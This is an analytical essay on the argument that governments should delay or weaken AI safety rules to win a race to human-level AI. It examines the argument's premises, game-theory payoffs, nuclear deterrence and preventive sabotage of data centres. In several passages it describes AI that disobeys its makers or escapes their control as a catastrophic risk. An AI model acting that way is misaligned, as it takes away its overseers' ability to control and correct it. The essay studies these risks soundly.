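# Why governments may delay or weaken AI rules in the race to build human-level AI first

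## The argument and the terms it uses

Supporters of the racing argument against AI regulation claim that whoever first builds AI that matches people at thinking work will gain decisive power. Because safety rules take time, they conclude that a government does best to delay or weaken its own rules when a rival country is also developing advanced AI. The legal scholar Abiri, who criticizes this idea, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

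President Donald Trump gave a short version of the argument on September 13, 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He had acted on similar reasoning in May, when he called off an executive order on AI that might have got in the way of the American lead, Fortune (2026) reported. Trump did not reject rules outright, and said the same day, "We can put guardrails". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, also wanted some safety measures, so long as the country kept its edge over China.

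### The five premises

Trump did not explain what it means to win AI, or what the winner gets. Spelled out in full, the reasoning needs five premises:

1. Developers can build human-level AI soon, and a rival country is trying to.
2. The first country to build it gains decisive power.
3. That country's lead lasts long enough for it to use the power.
4. Safety rules cost the country that adopts them part of its lead.
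5. This loss outweighs the harm the rules would prevent.

The conclusion is that each government does best to delay or weaken its rules.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the wider case for racing before arguing against it. They say it assumes that human-level AI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a country the means to dominate others, that a nation's security depends on who gets those means, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. On their account, a racing government's priorities are to avoid slowing its own developers with rules and to slow its competitors. That works as a definition of racing, but it skips the step from wanting to be first to avoiding rules. A country can badly want to be first and still find that a particular rule does it no harm, or helps it more than it harms it. Premises 4 and 5 make that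 step explicit.

Premise 5 can be written as d × V > H, where V is the value to a country of coming first instead of second, d is the amount by which a rule lowers the country's chance of coming first, and H is the harm the country can expect the rule to prevent. As an example with invented numbers, suppose V is 100 and a duty to test new models cuts the country's chance of winning from 80 to 78 percent. The expected loss is 0.02 × 100, or 2. If the duty prevents an expected harm of 3, the government should keep it, even though V is much larger than H.

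People who make the argument tend to focus on V. But a very large V is not enough to prove their case, because AI powerful enough to make the prize enormous could also do enormous damage if its makers lost control of it, so H grows too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that human extinction may be substantially worse for a country than a rival's domination. A newer critique, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), considers loss of control alongside two older dangers of arms races, being overtaken and starting a war.

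If premise 4 is false of some rule, the race gives a government no reason to delay that rule. If premise 2 is false, V is smaller but still above zero, because faster progress would still be worth something. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a government would then have much less to fear from losing, since it might catch up.

This argument is advice, and whether governments follow it is a separate, factual question. A government might weaken its rules because companies lobbied it, and cite China because that sounds better. Another might accept all five premises and regulate anyway because voters insist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the two questions separately, arguing both that racing is in no country's interest and that no race to human-level AI was under way when they wrote in 2025. Governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, researchers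 still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models were free to download. That evidence is more than a year old, but Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

However, the advice can affect whether premise 1 is true. A government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join one, so the premise may become true partly because people believed it.

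### What the terms mean

Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most or all of the thinking work people do. Writers differ on how capable it must be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require a system at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, while the 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues only requires competence in most cognitive tasks. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott, a former American diplomat, thinks this vagueness undermines the whole image of a race. A moon landing is an event everyone can see, whereas AI improves continuously and AGI may be realized gradually, with no finish line.

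Scott's objection somewhat weakens the usual argument, because being first requires a defined goal to reach. A defender can reply that the prize goes to whoever is far enough ahead, even without such a goal, but premises 2 and 3 then depend on how far is enough. The vagueness also makes forecasts harder to interpret. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here.

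Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. Many statements of the racing argument switch between AGI and superintelligence. They describe a race to AGI, but the power that makes the race worth winning belongs to superintelligence. The idea connecting the two is that human-level AI would take over AI research and quickly produce something much better. Someone who doubts that idea can still hold premise 2, but must base it on what human-level AI could do by itself, for instance as a vast and cheap workforce.

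Safety rules are binding duties on AI developers, such as testing their models, reporting incidents, securing their systems against theft, paying for harm they cause, or waiting before building or releasing a model. The term excludes voluntary schemes. For example, the order that Trump eventually signed set up government testing of powerful models before release (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), but companies may decline to take part. The term also excludes copyright law, although OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has cited the race with China to argue against copyright restrictions.

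Premise 4 may not be equally true of all these duties. A required wait causes delay by design, but a security duty that stops a rival from stealing a finished model may protect the country's lead.

Slow-walking means deliberately delaying, weakening or not enforcing rules, rather than being unable to make them in time. Some invented cases illustrate this difference.

Suppose a law requires developers to test their models against a technical standard that engineers have not finished writing, so the ministry in charge postpones the requirement by a year. This is not slow-walking, because nobody can comply with an unfinished standard. It would be slow-walking if the ministry had denied the standards body the staff it needed, or if it postponed the requirement again after the standard was finished.

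Suppose a ministry has a finished bill but holds it back until a rival country passes a similar one. The ministry is slow-walking, because it could act and chooses not to. The term is neutral, and the delay may even be sensible.

A ministry is also slow-walking if it has a strict law and the inspectors and powers to enforce it, but never opens a case. If parliament passed the law but provided no money for inspectors, the ministry is unable to enforce it, and the suspicion of slow-walking falls on parliament instead.

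All these cases look much the same from outside, because a rule has been adopted, or nearly adopted, but has no effect. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the obstacle was real, what officials wrote at the time, and what they did once the obstacle was gone. Slow-walking by itself also does not prove that a government is following the racing argument. The ministry that opens no cases may only be sparing a local company a fine. Of the three ministries, only the one waiting for a rival to legislate has a motive that clearly involves the rival.

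### Races and games

"Race to the top" has two nearly opposite meanings. In discussions of national strategy, it can mean a race to have the most capable AI before anyone else. Elsewhere it means competition that raises standards, as when carmakers try to beat one another's crash-test scores. A race to the bottom is competition in which each side lowers its safety standards because the others might lower theirs. A race to the top in capability can therefore also be a race to the bottom in safety. Rendall and colleagues warn that striving to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and on the rules that govern them.

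Whether it has to end that way is a question for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game in this sense consists of players, the choices open to each, and the result of every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how much a player values a result, and often only the order of the numbers matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to show how supporters of racing see the situation:

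| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If both countries hold back, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing, so this is not an equilibrium. If only one races, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by joining in, so this is not an equilibrium either. If both race, a country that stops alone drops from 2 to 0, so neither stops. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium here, though both countries would prefer that both hold back, which gives each a payoff of 3.

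An equilibrium, then, can be worse for everybody than another outcome. It also depends entirely on the payoffs the modeller chose. The 4 for racing alone is based on premises 2 and 3, and the 2 for racing together is based on a judgment that the dangers of a race are bearable. Someone who doubts those things will choose different payoffs and may get a different equilibrium, or more than one, and nobody can tell from the mathematics alone whose payoffs are right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs as a description of the real world.

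### Where the argument came from

The oldest part of the argument is the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would design better machines still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good wanted the machine built soon for humanity's sake, and his reasoning did not involve rival states.

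Good brought international rivalry into the argument later, in a 1998 note about his own life. He suspected that the word "survival" in his earlier argument should now be "extinction", because he thought international competition meant people could not stop the machines from taking over. The filmmaker Barrat found the note among Good's papers and thinks hardly anybody had seen it, according to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

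By then Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had already made a similar argument about law. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that laws forbidding these advances merely assure "that someone else will get them first". This is close to premise 4, but Vinge was writing about outright bans, which put a country at a far greater disadvantage than a duty to test or report. He was also predicting that superhuman AI would come whatever governments did, not advising them to loosen their rules.

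In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Paul Triolo, a critic of American export controls on AI chips, describes how the idea reached Washington in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He says that researchers who worried in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of AI in general came to worry about China in particular, and that officials adopted the belief that whichever country reached AGI first would hold this advantage. Triolo adds that Bostrom did not have great-power rivalry in mind. That claim may be too strong, since Rendall and colleagues cite the same book among works arguing that a state, or some other group, could use superintelligence to take over the world.

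President Vladimir Putin had already stated the idea on September 1, 2017, in a lesson broadcast for the start of the Russian school year. He told pupils that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", a line often quoted as a threat. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reports that he also called a monopoly strongly undesirable and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead, as it shares nuclear technology. He gave up nothing by making this promise. He asserted premise 2 but drew no conclusion from it about rules.

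Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made most of this argument in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, which was reportedly read in American policy circles. He illustrates premise 2 with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. If the intelligence explosion were fast, a lead of a few months might be enough. The analogy depends on that forecast of compressed progress, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down. He also treats an all-out Chinese effort as something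 to plan for, without having shown that there will be one.

Aschenbrenner's view of rules is more complicated than the argument people draw from him. He warns that China could overtake the United States if it were willing to apply less caution, including less "unreasonable regulation and delay". But he wants a long lead partly so that the leader can stop at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure its systems are safe. He writes that this would be possible with a lead of two years but not two months. He calls hopes of a safety treaty fanciful, because each side would fear that the other was about to break out. His advice therefore depends on a government judging, in the middle of a race and with poor information about its rival, whether its lead is long enough to give some of it up.

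## Whether the first country to build human-level AI would gain decisive power

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 300 publications and concluded that human-level AI could greatly change which countries hold economic and military power. It also found that experts disagree about how large the change would be. Premise 2 of the racing argument is the stronger claim that the change would be decisive.

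### What makes an advantage decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages" that would enable their holder to achieve "complete world domination". A country could have this capability and never use it. The advantage also depends on what rivals have. A system that would overwhelm today's armies might achieve little against a rival whose own system is a few months behind.

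A military advantage falls well short of decisive power. Mateusz, who wrote about the racing argument for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and counts all three wars as failures. Iraq is a doubtful example, since the United States did overthrow the government it went to fight. But in none of the three wars did superior weapons let it decide how the country would be run afterwards, at least not with the losses and expense it was willing to accept.

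Economic leadership lets a country pay for a larger army and withhold goods that others need, but other countries can still refuse its demands. Influence over standards gives a country even less power. For example, companies around the world follow the European Union's data protection rules to keep their European customers, but this influence would not let the EU govern China.

Supporters of racing often use vaguer terms. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both as equivalent to Bostrom's idea, which may attribute a stronger claim to these supporters than their argument needs. China could remain independent and impossible to invade even if a rival had robust military superiority over it. That superiority would still be worth having, but V, the value of coming first instead of second, would be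 far smaller than if the loser faced subjugation.

Mateusz also distinguishes two claims that premise 2 combines: that AI capable of giving a superpower this advantage is possible, and that the United States could build it in present conditions, soon enough to justify the effort. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the second, and only the second is a reason to change policy now.

### How AI might confer it

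Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, listed five national security problems that AGI could cause. The first is "wonder weapons". Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that such a weapon would emerge suddenly and give a large advantage to whoever had it first. The second problem is a broader shift in the balance of power. The other three are amateurs learning to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems acting as independent agents, and instability while countries compete.

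Most supporters of racing begin with Good's intelligence explosion, which could be fast because a laboratory can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, because AI agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. They also report that more than half the experts in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A country with a few years of such progress might have weapons and defences that a rival without it could not understand.

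Mateusz replies that nobody knows what conditions such an explosion needs or where it would stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country has a decisive advantage only while it controls its own AI. They add that very rapid improvement, which is supposed to create the advantage, also makes people more likely to lose control.

Faster research could lead to new weapons, such as drone swarms that coordinate themselves or much more accurate guided missiles. In recent wars, Azerbaijan's early adoption of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Ukraine used drones to stall Russian advances. A country that could design such weapons several generations ahead of everyone else might win a conventional war before its opponent worked out how to respond.

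However, a country still has to manufacture a new weapon and train people to use it. Mitre told the senators that, historically, adopting a new technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that a country could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance. Armies need weapons in large numbers, and the robots that could build them are improving more slowly than AI's reasoning. This objection is strongest for the first few years and would be much weaker if AI learned to run factories well.

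Cyber operations are the fastest of these routes because software does not need factories. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 percent of human programmers. A country with such a model might find so many weaknesses in an enemy's networks that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", disabling the enemy's ability to retaliate with its own cyberattacks. It could then blind the enemy's radar and cut its communications just as conventional forces attacked.

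A defender can use similar AI to find and repair the same weaknesses, so the attacker's advantage depends heavily on whether the defender has such AI. The defender can also disconnect its most important systems from outside networks (air-gapping). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even states with strong cyber capabilities have rarely used them to do severe, targeted damage during wars. But their evidence dates from 2022, before AI could do much hacking by itself, so it is weak evidence of what AI could do with the skills of a million expert programmers.

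None of this would give the leading country world domination while a rival could still destroy its cities. The most ambitious claim is therefore that AI could disable a rival's nuclear forces. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could retaliate after being attacked (a second-strike capability). They hide weapons in submarines and on trucks so that some will survive. Better sensors and analysis might locate all these weapons, and fast autonomous weapons or cyberattacks might destroy them or the systems that control them. Alternatively, AI might design a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived. Either would free the leading country from the main restraint nuclear powers now place on one another.

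### Why nuclear deterrence might survive

The political scientist James Fearon thinks neither achievement is likely. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He uses "AGI" to include superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on AI stopping at the human level.

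Fearon argues that nuclear weapons let even a weak state do unbearable harm to a strong one, because they can reach its cities directly. In earlier wars, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker.

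A disarming first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has 200 warheads and an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, and on average two would survive. If AI raised the chance for each warhead to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying all of them would rise to about 82 percent, which would still leave the attacker with almost a one-in-five risk of nuclear retaliation.

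A real attacker would not even know these percentages. The operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the actual enemy. An AI system could run simulations, but they would rely on assumptions about hidden equipment and human behaviour that nobody could check. Fearon doubts that any system, however intelligent, could reliably estimate the chance of success.

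The rival would also respond, perhaps by adding decoys, moving weapons at random or hiding some of them in new places. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues in a 2023 book on AI and nuclear war that combining data from so many sensors may take more computation than any realistic computer could do in time. If AI made missile submarines easy to find at sea, the great powers could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot go.

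The calculation with 200 warheads assumes that the attacker must destroy each one separately. A single successful cyberattack on the command system, however, might disable them all at once. Fearon argues that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. A worried country could also isolate its nuclear systems more strictly and give crews printed tables of random codes. These measures look feasible, but the country must take them before it is attacked.

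A perfect missile defence would be harder still. An attacker can send missiles that change course unpredictably and surround them with decoys. It could also avoid using missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. A desperate country could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities beforehand. Drug smugglers cross well-guarded borders every day, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

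If Fearon is right, the first country to build AGI could not safely conquer or freely coerce another nuclear power, so it would not dominate the world completely. It could still gain a good deal of power. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country seize marginal territory, and that China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would have much less protection than North Korea has, so they have more reason to fear a rival's lead than the United States or China does.

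Fearon's argument also depends on timing. Many of his countermeasures would take years to build, and he says having time to adjust would help the defender. Existing arsenals include hidden and mobile weapons, so a rival would not start from nothing. Still, a very sudden jump in AI would be more dangerous than the same improvement spread over a decade.

### What a superintelligence would have to do

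Each countermeasure in Fearon's account responds to a particular threat. A defender of premise 2 can reply that a superintelligence, unlike a fixed weapon, could anticipate a countermeasure and design around it, and could try several methods of attack at once, including some nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare people wondering how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had questioned how anyone could usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

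The comparison with gorillas is a good reason not to be confident, but it does not show that any particular feat is possible. Greater intelligence would not let a system exceed the speed of light or know the result of a coin toss that a general makes in a closed room. The system might get around the coin toss by influencing the general. Fearon therefore thinks that ruling out every kind of nuclear retaliation would require something close to mind control over almost everyone involved.

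To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear rival, the first country to build human-level AI would need the AI to find or neutralize every means of retaliation, including weapons outside the normal arsenal, before the rival noticed and fired or dispersed its weapons. The country would also need good grounds to believe the plan would work the first time. The AI would have to remain obedient throughout, since a system able to defeat a nuclear state could presumably defeat the country that built it too.

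Manipulating people with AI might not be enough to meet these requirements. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that AI systems persuade people better than human experts do. But persuading many people is far easier than making sure that no submarine crew, officer or smuggler retaliates. Fearon expects better propaganda to produce more distrust and division rather than obedience. He calls it fanciful to suppose that AI could quickly make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted.

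He also objects to the argument that a country should race because AI might be able to do literally anything. If AI could be that powerful, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it. The sensible policy would then be to stop such work everywhere, by force if necessary. This is a good objection to unlimited claims about superintelligence. It works less well against the narrower claim that AI could break nuclear deterrence but would remain under democratic control, although anyone who makes that claim has to explain why the control would hold.

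### What one country could compel with the only atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. This is the closest any state has come to sole possession of a revolutionary weapon.

The atomic bomb's first and greatest apparent success was Japan's surrender within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan that same week, and historians still dispute which event mattered more. Soviet troops also left northern Iran in 1946 after American and United Nations pressure, though there is little evidence that the United States made a nuclear threat.

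In Europe, the United States gained much less from its atomic monopoly. Stalin kept his armies in the eastern half of the continent and refused an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, and President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Western powers kept West Berlin by supplying it by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, but they did not force him out of eastern Europe.

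The American monopoly on the atomic bomb also did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the West should threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of the bomb, but the United States never made this threat. Soviet scientists had begun work on a bomb during World War II, and Stalin greatly expanded their project after Hiroshima. Spies had given them important parts of the American design.

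The results were poor partly because the United States had few bombs, roughly nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. Propeller aircraft had to carry them from distant bases, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Americans also wanted their soldiers home. The United States might have achieved more if it had been willing to kill millions of people and fight another world war. Under Bostrom's definition, its restraint alone does not prove that it lacked a decisive advantage. But the record does show that a country can be the first to have a terrible weapon and still be unable to impose its terms without intolerable consequences.

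The American nuclear monopoly is a limited guide to AI. Unlike an atomic bomb, AI might help design better versions of itself, and a laboratory can copy software far more quickly than the United States could make plutonium. AI would also have uses short of mass killing, so its owner could apply pressure in situations where a nuclear threat would not be believable. These differences could make an AI monopoly much more powerful than the American nuclear monopoly was. But a country with the only superintelligence would face a better-armed opponent than Truman did, because China has nuclear weapons today and the Soviet Union had none during the American monopoly.

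### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant that AGI would bring a decisive advantage and argue that racing for it would still be a mistake. They list five kinds of catastrophe: preventive war, misuse of AGI by whoever controls it, AI that disobeys its makers, a series of disruptions that brings down society, and a gradual transfer of decisions to AI until people no longer control their institutions. Technical work to make AI obedient helps most with disobedience. It could not by itself stop an owner from abusing an obedient system or persuade a frightened rival not to attack.

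Dealing with those dangers requires laws, treaties and public debate, which governments cannot speed up at will. Racing leaves less time for them and encourages secrecy. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slower progress would also slow their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some merit. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use if a government feels unable to stop development.

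Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first country to build human-level AI would gain decisive power. Progress may be more continuous than people who expect such an advantage tend to imagine, with no particular level of AI at which a country could defeat everyone below it. The leader's power would then depend on the size of its lead. A country at AI level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but might not dominate one at level 29. The rival could also close the gap by stealing the finished model. When they wrote, AI companies were generally believed to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, on which the fifth level can withstand the most determined and well-funded states. They did not think companies could reach the higher levels with a few months of quick repairs.

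Their payoff table changes accordingly. They cut each country's payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the added risk of catastrophe, and cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage:

| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

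Mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, because neither country would gain by being the only one to race. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a country that stopped alone would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. A government that distrusted its rival would still choose to race, since in this table racing never gives a country less than holding back and gives it more if the other country races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country can influence its rival's choice through cooperation and perhaps deterrence, and that refraining from racing is itself one way to do so.

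### Why a rival might attack before the project finished

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang question whether a rival would let the leading country finish its AI project and use the result. A state that believes another is about to gain permanent power over it has a strong reason to wreck the other's project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and present it as a description of how states would deter one another.

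*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome. Its methods for stopping the rival could range from secret sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that the targets could include power supplies as well as the data centres where companies train AI. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that the United States might threaten Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might threaten American ones.

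This creates a difficulty for premise 2, because the more decisive the prize seems, the stronger the rival's motive to prevent anyone from winning it. If s is the chance that a rival stops the project, the expected value of the prize falls from V to (1 − s) × V, before subtracting losses in any war that follows. A larger V tends to raise s by making the rival more willing to attack. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman similarly argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating, as part of what they call a trust dilemma. Aschenbrenner's plan has the same problem. Rendall and colleagues observe that he seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

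Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and each country would be attacking a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless. Yet they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself rapidly.

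Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that threats of sabotage might gain some time, but they do not expect them to work for long because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is "a moving target". Developers keep finding methods that need less computing power and ways to spread training across many sites, so large data centres may eventually become unnecessary. If companies also learned to keep out spies and hackers, missile strikes would be the only threat left. A country might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there. The scheme also works only if governments already believe that the other side would attack, which is hard to achieve while the power of AI is still in dispute.

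### What leaders believe AI can do

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the risk of war depends less on how close a country is to AGI, or on what AGI can really do, than on what leaders believe about both. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is impossible, a government that believes otherwise might attack to prevent one. Such beliefs could also distort safety policy. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who fear falling behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

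Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy the results, and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private laboratory. A government that thought this way would see little reason to launch a preventive attack, which would destroy the research it hoped to copy.

To discourage attacks, a country can protect its AI facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rival that an attack is unnecessary. Threats work poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace, and protection can conflict with reassurance, because a country cannot both secure its data centres and leave them exposed as proof of good intentions. Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its military, especially if its rival is already nervous. He concedes that the American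 government has fairly little influence over what people say about AGI, because companies and individuals seeking investment have strong reasons to make large claims.

The contributors disagree about whether going faster would help. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when countries must guess at one another's capabilities and intentions. A quick and open race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks the speed of competition is itself the danger, because it rewards companies and countries for neglecting safety and security. If he is right, competing quickly may also make them more secretive, whereas Kreps's argument depends on openness. A country that hurried in secret would shorten the uncertain period but increase the uncertainty during it.

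*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for a rival's progress without relying on winning the race or slowing AI down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces, whichever country reached AGI first. To the extent that these preparations made coming second survivable, they would reduce V, and therefore how much the country would lose by adopting a safety rule that delayed it.

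## How long a lead in AI lasts

Premise 3 of the racing argument is that the first country to build human-level AI keeps its lead long enough to use its power. Suppose that country needs a year after building the AI to do something its rival cannot undo. If the rival builds an equal system after eight months, it has four months to prepare a defence with AI as good as the leader's. The leader would still gain something from its head start, but probably not decisive power. If q is the chance that the lead lasts long enough, a decisive prize worth 100 is worth q × 100 to a government deciding whether to race. If the chance is one in five, that is 20.

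Nobody can measure how far ahead the first country to reach human-level AI will be. The closest evidence is the current gap between American and Chinese models, which could widen or close before then.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score for each model. For every day since 2023, it measures how long ago the best American model last scored the same as the best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, it found an average lag of seven months. The longest lag was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, and the shortest was four months. Averaging over days matters because the lag is shortest when a new Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one.

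The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it tested in April 2026. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, assuming that a model's chance of answering correctly depends on the difference between the two. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The tests that DeepSeek chose to report implied a lag of only two months.

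Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one university-run mathematics competition for school students, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 78 percent. Old tests that both models nearly ace cannot show a gap, and developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate is more believable than a developer's own.

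The gap then narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a Chinese model from June 2026 as capable as an American one from December 2025, a lag of about six months overall and only about four in cyber skills. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in a test of website coding. Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

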